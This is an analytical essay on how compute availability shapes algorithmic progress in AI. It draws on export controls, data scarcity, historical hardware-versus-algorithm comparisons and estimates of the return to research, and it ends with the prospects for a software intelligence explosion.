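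The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early signs of both predicted effects. People familiar with Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

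The rule did not cause the change of direction, because Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect and must have developed the design earlier. The rule is also not the only cause of the slowdown. GLM-5.5 was already late because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing other developers from distilling their models. Distillation saves compute, so Chinese developers are losing a substitute for compute at the same time as compute itself.

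A commenter on a post by Josephson gives a rough estimate that can be compared with Moonshot's expectation. The commenter guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. The guess assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of compute, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would also reduce the number of researchers, and progress would be about 3.5 times slower. A release schedule doesn't measure algorithmic progress directly, because a company with fewer chips also takes longer to train each model, even if its research goes as fast as before.

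The new rule could still provide a good test in a year or two. Some Chinese laboratories relied heavily on rented foreign chips and others didn't, so researchers could compare how much of each group's published work is about saving compute, before and after November 2026. They would need to allow for laboratories that saw the rule coming, and for the dispute over distillation.

### Research on small budgets

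University researchers have been short of compute for years. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compares the GPU capacity reported in papers from leading conferences on language processing. The projects with the most capacity are concentrated in large models, models that write code, systems that combine text with images or sound, and new datasets and evaluations. Researchers with less capacity are therefore less common in these areas.

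The survey also found that 30.4% of papers involving China were in the top fifth for reported GPU capacity in their year, the highest share of any country. Chinese companies may account for much of this, and chip counts don't show how many a company would have bought without export controls. But Chinese researchers who publish at conferences don't seem to have been short of GPUs compared with researchers elsewhere.

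We can't tell from this evidence whether small budgets change what academics look for. People who want to build large models may move to places with large clusters, which would produce the same pattern. A better test could use programmes that award computing time, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot. Researchers who narrowly won an award should resemble those who narrowly missed one, so a later difference in their choice of topics would probably be due to the compute.

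Methods from small experiments sometimes carry over to very large models. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed the optimizer Muon in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using it for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model because it made training faster and more stable. The report gives no figure for how much compute Muon saved at that size, and the best new optimizers have tended to lose much of their advantage as models grow.

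Other methods need repairs before they work in deep models. In a design called hyper-connections, several parallel streams carry information past each layer, and the model learns a matrix that mixes them. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked, a problem that a researcher working only with shallow models might never have seen. If each layer amplified the signal by only 5%, 60 layers would amplify it nearly 19-fold. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

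A method's benefit at scale is easier to predict when it follows from simple arithmetic. Multi-query attention stores one set of keys and values for all the heads in a layer, so researchers can calculate how much memory it saves in a model of any size. Josephson calls it a compute-dependent method because its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, when memory was a minor concern, and its value became clear only later. A commenter replies that the saving was predictable from the start, and that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all began in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. The effect of multi-query attention on a model's quality is harder to calculate, so a developer would still want to test that.

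Academics are at the greatest disadvantage in such tests. Before using 8-bit training in V3, DeepSeek tried it on a model with about 230 billion parameters and roughly a trillion tokens. The company's figures for operations per token imply that this trial took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the compute for V3. The four GPUs that a typical academic can use would need about three years to run it, even if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

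### When text is scarcer than compute

Developers can also run short of data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports three times as many, 45 trillion including images, for a model released 21 months later. The training compute of frontier models would have risen about 17-fold in that time at its usual growth rate of fivefold a year. If compute keeps growing faster than the supply of good text, the theory predicts that researchers will look for ways to use more compute on each token.

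When data is short, the simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, until additional compute brought almost no benefit.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. Larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised it. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented this, and the best setting was 30 times the usual one. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which uses more compute but no new text. They estimate that a developer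 with unlimited compute who combined all of these measures could match the standard approach with about a fifth of the data.

An average of many models would take a lot of compute to run, so Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate it. This model was an eighth of the size and kept 83% of the benefit. Their experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. They extrapolate that the saving would persist with more data, but nobody has shown this near commercial scale.

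Developers can also use compute to generate new text. Moonshot's report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) compares models trained on encyclopedia articles. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten reworded versions answered 28.9%. The amount of training was about the same, but rewording the articles took additional compute. Synthetic data also matters after pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms at that stage and instead improved its automated systems for creating tasks and practice environments.

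These methods use compute to save data, as the theory predicts, and Kim and colleagues say they chose the problem because compute was growing faster than text on the web. The effect on the direction of research is more visible here than in DeepSeek's case, since researchers would have little reason to study unlimited compute if chips were the main constraint. But researchers have seen the data shortage coming for years, and no sudden event caused it. No study seems to have measured whether the share of work on data efficiency rose with the shortage. Better ways of generating text would also have made synthetic data more popular even if ordinary text had remained plentiful.

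### Saving memory

Memory has become a pressing constraint as people use AI agents, which read long documents and run for hours. With a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's largest V4 model needs only 10% of the KV cache and 27% of the operations per new token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. It merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and some of its layers use only the most relevant merged entries.

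V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing stored entries across several layers and keeping them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens therefore take less than a gigabyte instead of nearly 400.

DeepSeek also found a way to save disk storage by doing a little more computation. Besides the main cache, every layer keeps detailed information about a window of the most recent tokens. If the system discards this information between requests, it can rebuild it exactly by reprocessing the end of the text, but a model with 40 layers would have to reprocess 40 windows' worth. DeepSeek instead reprocesses one window and accepts an approximate result, which it found made almost no difference to performance.

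*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the company concentrated on memory because earlier methods had already greatly reduced the number of operations needed to process long texts, so storing and moving data had become a larger part of the problem. The theory predicts this response when inputs are complementary.

The memory case only partly tests the theory. The motive is clear and the measured change is large, but the change is in one company's product rather than in how a field divides its effort. The shortage also came partly from AI's own success, since agents created the demand for long texts. DeepSeek had been reducing the cache since 2024, before agents were in wide use, so some of the later savings might have come anyway.

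## Is compute the cause? Testing the link against other explanations

Computer hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates in several fields that have little to do with neural networks. In examples the economist Robin Hanson discussed in 2013 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the two rates were well within a factor of two of each other. He thought this similarity needed an explanation. Huge companies, with a great deal of coordination, had made hardware about a million times cheaper in four decades, while algorithms came from many small groups of specialists who watched and copied one another.

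| Task | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A production-planning problem | 15 years | 1,000× | 43,000× | 61% |
| Systems of equations with mostly zero coefficients | 25 years | 10⁴× | 10⁶× | 60% |
| Motion of many bodies that attract one another | 30 years | 10⁷× | 10¹⁰× | 59% |

Hanson also quoted a draft by Katja Grace, which MIRI later published as *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in chess, Go and several physics simulations to hardware. Across all six domains, which included factoring large numbers and machine learning, gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware.

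The data are poor. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy and said she picked the physics simulations because software had clearly improved them. Hanson's examples may have a similar selection bias, since people are more likely to publish such a comparison when the software progress is impressive. Fields where algorithms barely improved may therefore be missing.

### Hanson's case for hardware

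Hanson considered several reasons why hardware and algorithms might improve together. Both are digital technologies, which people can analyse by formal reasoning, but many other digital technologies improve much more slowly. Engineers in both fields use software, but they don't usually give better software tools much credit for their progress. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, though Hanson had never heard the history told that way.

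He preferred the experiment effect, in which there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but researchers can't explore most of them until hardware improves. He later added the adoption effect as another possibility, since people may already know better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines. He didn't discuss whether hardware changes which algorithms people look for.

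Better hardware could be the main cause of better algorithms even if algorithms improved much more slowly than hardware. For example, each tenfold improvement in hardware might lead to only a twofold improvement in algorithms. Hanson's explanation accounts for the similar rates only if a tenfold improvement in hardware leads to roughly a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and he gave no reason why it should.

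These older fields have one advantage over AI as evidence. Manufacturers sold faster processors to everyone who used computers, and the people who wrote production-planning software didn't pay to develop them. Better planning software is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the growth in hardware.

### How his predictions have fared

By 2013, serial hardware, which carries out one step after another, was no longer improving quickly, but parallel hardware still was. Hanson expected progress in serial algorithms to slow and progress in parallel ones to continue. He also expected all algorithms to improve more slowly once parallel hardware slowed too.

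Optimization software gives some support to the prediction about serial algorithms. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and colleagues, 2022) compares software from the start and end of that period. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. That is about 16% a year for hardware and 12–22% a year for algorithms. Both rates were higher in the production-planning example, which covers an earlier period, at about 58% a year for hardware and 104% for algorithms.

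So both rates fell a lot, as Hanson's explanation implies. But the earlier figures describe a single problem that people often cite because the gain was so large, while the later ones are averages. The averages also understate progress, because the old software couldn't solve many of the newer problems in a reasonable time. And researchers may have found fewer improvements because they had already found the easiest ones.

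The move from LSTMs to Transformers fits the prediction about parallel algorithms, although Transformers also outperform LSTMs when researchers count operations instead of time. Nobody has been able to test the prediction of a general slowdown, because the supply of parallel computing power is still growing quickly.

### New programs on old machines

One way to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. Suppose an old machine can do a million steps in the time available and a new one can do 10 billion. The old program needs n² steps to solve a problem of size n. A new program could be streamlined and need n²/10,000 steps, or it could have high overhead and need 1,000 × n. The table shows the largest problem each program can solve on each machine.

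| Program | On the old machine | On the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| New, streamlined | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| New, high overhead | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

The historical record covers only the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new machine. Between those two runs, the largest solvable problem grew 10,000-fold, whether the new program was streamlined or high-overhead. Only running the new program on the old machine would distinguish the two cases, since the old program on the new machine would perform the same in both. The streamlined program would have given the same proportional gain on the old machine. The high-overhead program would have been useless there, so its whole benefit is an adoption effect.

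The example also shows why it can be misleading to give each cause a percentage. On a logarithmic scale, the high-overhead program gets half the credit if an analyst adds it after the new machine, but none if the analyst adds it first. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages over all possible orders and would give the program 25%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used this method for image classification and attributed about 45% of progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. These shares resemble those Hanson collected, but they come from a statistical model fitted to past results, not from rerunning new methods on old hardware.

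Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider did run such a test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). SAT solvers look for a set of true or false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. The team compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In chess, IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A LessWrong user called hippke estimated in 2020 that the program Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

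Adoption can't explain much of this progress, since the new programs work well on the old machines, but the experiment effect still could. Stockfish's developers decide whether to accept a change by having the program play thousands of test games on computers lent by volunteers. The finished program runs on a machine from 1994, but developers with only such machines could hardly have tested so many changes. A crossed test also can't show why the developers tried those changes and not others, so it doesn't measure the direction effect.

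Researchers can make a similar comparison in AI by finding a new model that took as much compute to train as an old one. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this gap, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

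A larger training run can't explain that gain, because the newer model didn't have one. This is evidence that much of the recent progress would remain at 2020 training budgets. But the comparison leaves out two other uses of compute. OpenAI had five more years of experiments to draw on when it trained the newer model, and it could use larger models to prepare training data.

### Investment and researcher numbers

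Compute and algorithms could also improve together because the same investment pays for both. This is more plausible in AI than in the fields Hanson looked at, where different organisations developed the hardware and the algorithms. An AI company that attracts investors spends their money on chips, researchers and data. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. Public interest in AI has a similar effect, because it brings in customers and students as well as investors.

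If investment is the common cause, a company that could no longer get more chips might still make rapid algorithmic progress by hiring more people. It would make much less if compute itself were driving that progress.

The effect of adding researchers is hard to separate from the effect of adding compute, even with good data. Suppose a laboratory's staff grows 1.5-fold a year and its research compute grows fourfold. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, progress becomes 2.3 times as fast each year, and compute accounts for 74% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. A different formula, labour × compute^0.32, gives the same 2.3-fold increase but attributes only 52% of it to compute. As long as staff and compute keep growing at these rates, both formulas will fit the data equally well, no matter how many years it covers.

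### When better algorithms attract compute

Causation may also run in the opposite direction, with more efficient algorithms increasing demand for chips. After DeepSeek's success led many commentators to predict that demand would fall, Epoch AI published a 2025 essay giving two reasons why it might rise.

One alternative explanation is that a better algorithm raises the performance a developer can expect from a training run of any given size, which makes large runs more profitable. The methods in DeepSeek's V3 should have this effect, because they improve even the largest models. Distillation has a much weaker effect, since it mostly lets more developers match performance that someone has already reached.

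The other reason is that better algorithms make AI cheaper to use. Spending on AI then rises as a share of the economy if AI substitutes for the other things customers buy, such as human labour, and falls if it complements them.

Spending on computing equipment rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while computing became vastly cheaper. According to the essay, that share has since fallen to about 0.6%, possibly because most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one. Cheaper computing therefore doesn't always attract more spending, and the same could become true of AI if it stopped opening up new uses.

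The essay's main evidence that better algorithms increase spending is that investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress. This shows that better algorithms haven't stopped spending from growing, but not that they caused the growth. Investors might have been enthusiastic anyway, and might have spent even more on chips if the algorithms had been less efficient.

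Reverse causation is probably stronger for scale-dependent methods. A tenfold increase in training compute brings a tenfold increase in effective compute with method P from the earlier example, but nearly an 18-fold increase with method Q, so a laboratory that has just adopted Q has more reason to buy chips. Demand for experiment compute can rise in a similar way. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more of it once AI made its researchers more productive. If larger budgets then lead researchers to more methods like Q, growth in compute and progress in algorithms reinforce each other.

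### Why the growth curves can't settle it

Three invented histories show how different causes can produce the same trends. In each, compute grows a millionfold over a decade and algorithmic efficiency improves 10,000-fold.

| Main cause | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Gain in efficiency if compute had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute leads to better algorithms | 10⁶× | 10⁴× | 10× |
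| Better algorithms attract more compute | 10⁶× | 10⁴× | 10⁴× |
| Investment pays for both | 10⁶× | 10⁴× | 10⁴× |

In the history where compute leads to better algorithms, each tenfold increase in compute improves efficiency about 3.2-fold. Six such increases improve it 1,000-fold, and researchers find another factor of 10 that doesn't depend on compute, for a total of 10,000. In the history where better algorithms lead companies to buy more compute, researchers would have improved efficiency 10,000-fold whatever happened to hardware. Even without these improvements, companies would have increased their compute 100-fold, and each tenfold gain in efficiency leads them to increase it another tenfold, for a total of one million. In the last history, investors pay for both chips and researchers, and the researchers don't need the extra chips to make their discoveries.

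If compute and efficiency grow at steady rates, each is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the two lines are perfectly correlated. More years of data add nothing beyond the two growth rates. Researcher numbers, investment and anything else that has grown steadily since 2012 would correlate with efficiency just as well, so a strong correlation between compute and algorithmic progress is almost no evidence that compute caused the progress.

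Departures from the compute trend are more useful. If a late grid connection delays a laboratory's new data centre by a year, the laboratory's compute falls below trend for a reason unrelated to its algorithms. Economists could check whether its algorithmic progress then slows relative to other laboratories. They would still have to separate the effect of the missing compute from other effects of the delay, such as researchers leaving because they can't run their experiments.

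Timing is of limited help in testing whether compute steers research because, under the direction effect, researchers respond to the compute they expect, much as drug companies seem to have started work before their markets grew. A researcher who expects a large cluster in two years can invent a method for it now. A good algorithm can therefore appear before the chips to run it, even if compute influenced its invention.

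### When better laboratories also use more compute

These causal links also make it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines the effect of treating all laboratories as equally good in any given year, as the 2024 formula of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues does. A laboratory usually knows from small experiments how good its methods are before it decides how much compute or text to use.

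Whitfill simplified the formula to look only at the amount of training text, D. The same argument applies to the size of the model. A model's loss, L, then follows

ln L = constant − β × ln D − g × year − β × ε

where β is the benefit of more text, g is the yearly benefit of better methods, and ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is g/β, the yearly increase in text that would reduce the loss by as much as the year's better methods do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't observe ε, so they left it out.

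Suppose that, in the same year, one laboratory uses ten times as much text as another, and its better methods make each word worth twice as much. Its text is then worth 20 times as much in total. An analyst who thinks the methods are equal attributes this entire difference to the tenfold difference in quantity and overestimates β.

The mistake also distorts comparisons between years. Suppose the typical amount of text grows tenfold between two years and better methods triple the value of each word, so text is worth 30 times as much overall. The analyst attributes a factor of 20 to the extra text, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for better methods. Using the wrong β to convert that factor into an equivalent amount of text gives a gain of about 1.4-fold, less than half the true threefold gain.

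The bias reverses if laboratories with better methods use less text. Suppose the laboratory with ten times the text gets only half as much from each word. Its text is then equivalent to only five times as much, so the analyst underestimates β and the same threefold gain looks 13-fold.

Whitfill thinks companies with the largest collections of text may also have the best engineers for preparing it. Whitfill also thinks a company with very good methods may be able to stay ahead of its competitors without collecting as much text, and would then have little reason to spend more.

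One comparison suggests that the bias has inflated the estimates. β was about 0.37 in experiments that varied the amount of text while holding the methods fixed, but the 2024 paper estimated it at about 0.04. If the experiments are right and g is unaffected, the paper overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. That rate is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, though gpt-oss-20b also benefited from post-training. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

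Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and amounts of text from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the amount of text it used was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

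Better methods may lead a company to train larger models, which is one of the causal links under investigation. If they do, the usual estimates credit compute with some of the gains from those methods and understate algorithmic progress. To avoid this bias, Whitfill suggests random assignment or an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without affecting the quality of their algorithms. The US export controls come close, but they may also have changed which methods Chinese laboratories worked on.

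### Progress without much larger training runs

The strongest recent evidence against a simple dependence on training compute comes from Anthropic. In his December 2026 article on measuring model capabilities, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Claude models since 2023. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single training run.

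Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so most of these models used less than five times its training compute, yet they are far more capable. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, a frontier model in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 25 times as much as most of these models used. The adoption effect can't explain much of the difference in capability, because even the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, would grow only about 1.8-fold over a fivefold increase.

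The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment that it covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models, and it released this information while arguing, in a debate over regulation, that training compute is a poor guide to capability.

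机器之心 also gives examples of progress with almost no change in the pretrained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. In these cases developers gained more from reinforcement learning than from a better pretrained model. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, and neither company has published how much compute these models used.

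Ho also notes that capabilities rose over the year before his review with little growth in training compute. All this evidence counts against the adoption effect as the main cause of recent progress, but it has little bearing on the experiment effect. While most of Anthropic's training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, its total spending on compute grew about fourfold a year, and most of that went to research and development. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's algorithms may have improved so quickly because the company could test many more ideas.

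Anthropic is a useful case because the size of its training runs and its total supply of compute grew at very different rates. If compute drove the company's algorithmic progress, it probably did so mainly through research. But Anthropic's revenue and its use of AI in research grew over the same years, so this case can't separate the effect of research compute from the effects of investment or of the work AI systems did. Research compute remains a possible cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason, and Lorica adds that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

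Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026, compared with 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, so the difference overstates how much the company's best methods improved in those weeks. But Argon's score was also above the company's longer trend. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant acceleration from AI doing its research.

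This statement supports a role for compute, but the two causes it names increased together, and it doesn't give the contribution of each. It also leaves unclear whether the extra compute went into a larger training run or into experiments. If it went into a larger run, the score could have risen without any algorithmic progress.

A month later, in November, the company's explanation had changed. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Asked why Gemini had since recovered, the laboratory's new head credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The two explanations may be compatible, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they propose.

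## What follows for forecasts, fixed-compute research and compute limits

AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress even without more hardware. This might lead to a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a constant stock of chips. Whether this can happen depends partly on the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% rise in research effort.

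### Estimating the return to research

In a standard model of innovation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on research effort, R:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve. If the growth rate is steady, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, and

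return to research = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues use this result to estimate the return without knowing λ or β. They assume research effort triples every year, because staff numbers at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have each grown roughly that fast. The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so if efficiency also triples every year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

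| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Ho's best guess for all training | 2.1 |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate for pre-training | 1.0 |
| 2.5× | The MIT experiments, extrapolated to frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 1.5× | The MIT experiments at small scale | 0.37 |

The assumption about effort matters as much as the choice of row. If laboratories now increase their research effort tenfold a year, Ho's tenfold gain implies a return of 1.0 instead of 2.1. Such an increase is conceivable given how quickly OpenAI has expanded its use of coding models.

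The threefold and tenfold estimates also include the adoption effect, because training runs were growing at the time. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency triples in a year, but a factor of 1.4 comes from running method Q with four times the compute. Its researchers produced only the remaining factor of 2.1, so the return is about 0.7. If compute is fixed, the small-scale figure of 1.5 is a better guide, because it excludes the adoption effect.

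A fixed compute budget can still be large. In the revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the inventions made between 2012 and 2023 improve efficiency about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP but 3,360-fold at 10²². Developers with a constant 10²² FLOP throughout that period would have gained about 2.1-fold a year. But most of this gain came from the Transformer, which would already be in use if the field froze its compute today. The other changes together give a little under tenfold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. A return of about 0.4 is therefore a reasonable starting point for pre-training methods.

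It leaves out better data and post-training. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b includes both and shows a gain of two- to fivefold a year, which implies a return of 0.6 to 1.5. That range may be too high if compute were fixed, because OpenAI could use ever larger models to prepare the training data.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho describes a return of 1 as the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. That is correct if AI systems do all the research and every 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply the return by the effect of better algorithms on AI capability and by the effect of higher capability on research effort. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the product exceeds 1.

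They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. If the return is 1, the condition holds when each additional point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

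The actual effect seems smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the whole increase in productivity came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

If research effort rises by 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.59% to research effort. With a return of 1, this leads to a further efficiency gain of 0.59%, then one of 0.34%, and the gains shrink toward zero. With a return of 2.1, the further gain would be 1.2%, and each round would be larger than the last. With a return of 0.37, it would be only 0.2%, and research effort would have to rise by 42% per point for the gains to sustain themselves. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself,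 but this holds only if the return is below about 1.7.

Fixed compute could also weaken the other two factors. The 0.065-point figure is based on how training compute affects capability, so it applies to algorithms only if they have the same effect. Algorithms that need larger training runs would add less. More capable AI researchers would also add less to research effort if they had to wait for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results on how far researchers can replace experiments. But each capability point has become more valuable to research. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

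### Would research on fixed compute stall?

How much research on fixed compute can achieve depends on which of the two explanations for scale-dependence is right. If good algorithms need a lot of compute, the slow progress measured at small scale is roughly what such research can achieve. If researchers lacked an incentive to look for methods that work in small runs, progress on fixed compute could be faster than the measured rate.

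The estimated return on research effort depends on how fast effort on small-run methods grew. If total effort tripled every year, a 1.5-fold annual gain in efficiency gives a return of 0.37, but much of that effort went into methods for large runs. If effort on small-run methods grew only 1.5-fold a year, the return on it was 1. If those methods got a constant share of all effort, effort on them also tripled each year and the return was 0.37. Shifting research toward small-run methods would then help only a little. Raising their share from a tenth of research to all of it would eventually make algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. Nobody seems to have measured how this share has changed.

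People who look for methods that improve small training runs seem to find them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They credit algorithms with the whole reduction, but hardware probably contributed. The blog post on nanochat attributed a factor of 6 in a similar saving to cheaper hardware. Dividing the 700-fold reduction by 6 leaves an improvement of about twofold a year.

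AI agents have been less successful. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model used in the speedrun contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars brought almost nothing. People working on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what better systems could do.

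Forethought argues that scale-dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But it also argues that if each increase in compute unlocks a new pool of algorithms, past progress is a worse guide to future progress. An intelligence explosion that began when developers could train with 10³² FLOP might lead to the discovery of many algorithms that were useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

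Forethought suspects there is more room for improvement at larger scales. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that other primates can't. Similarly, organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten people well. These analogies support this view, but they don't indicate how hard the improvements would be to find.

Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. Researchers could get around it by finding methods that scale much better than today's, or many scale-independent ones, but he asks why they haven't found such methods already. A lack of incentive doesn't explain this, because every laboratory would have wanted these methods however much compute it expected to have. Incentives can explain only why researchers neglected methods that help small runs but do little for large ones.

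A change of research direction could give only limited help to a leading laboratory whose compute stopped growing now, because its researchers have long been looking for methods suited to runs of about the present size. The only gain would come from the effort they stopped spending on still larger runs. The incentive argument is much stronger for AI systems confined to a small fraction of today's compute, because fewer people have looked for methods suited to that scale.

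Ho thinks better data may offer a way around the bottleneck. AI systems might keep improving by building better environments for reinforcement learning, though the value of data could depend on scale too. After reviewing the evidence, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

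Laboratories may also be able to find methods for large runs without doing large experiments. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson replies in his guest post for Epoch AI that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than independent researchers have. But a laboratory that kept its present chips could keep running experiments of that size. Josephson's reply therefore gives more reason to expect trouble for laboratories with few chips than for those with a large stock that has stopped growing.

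### Forecasts with slower compute growth

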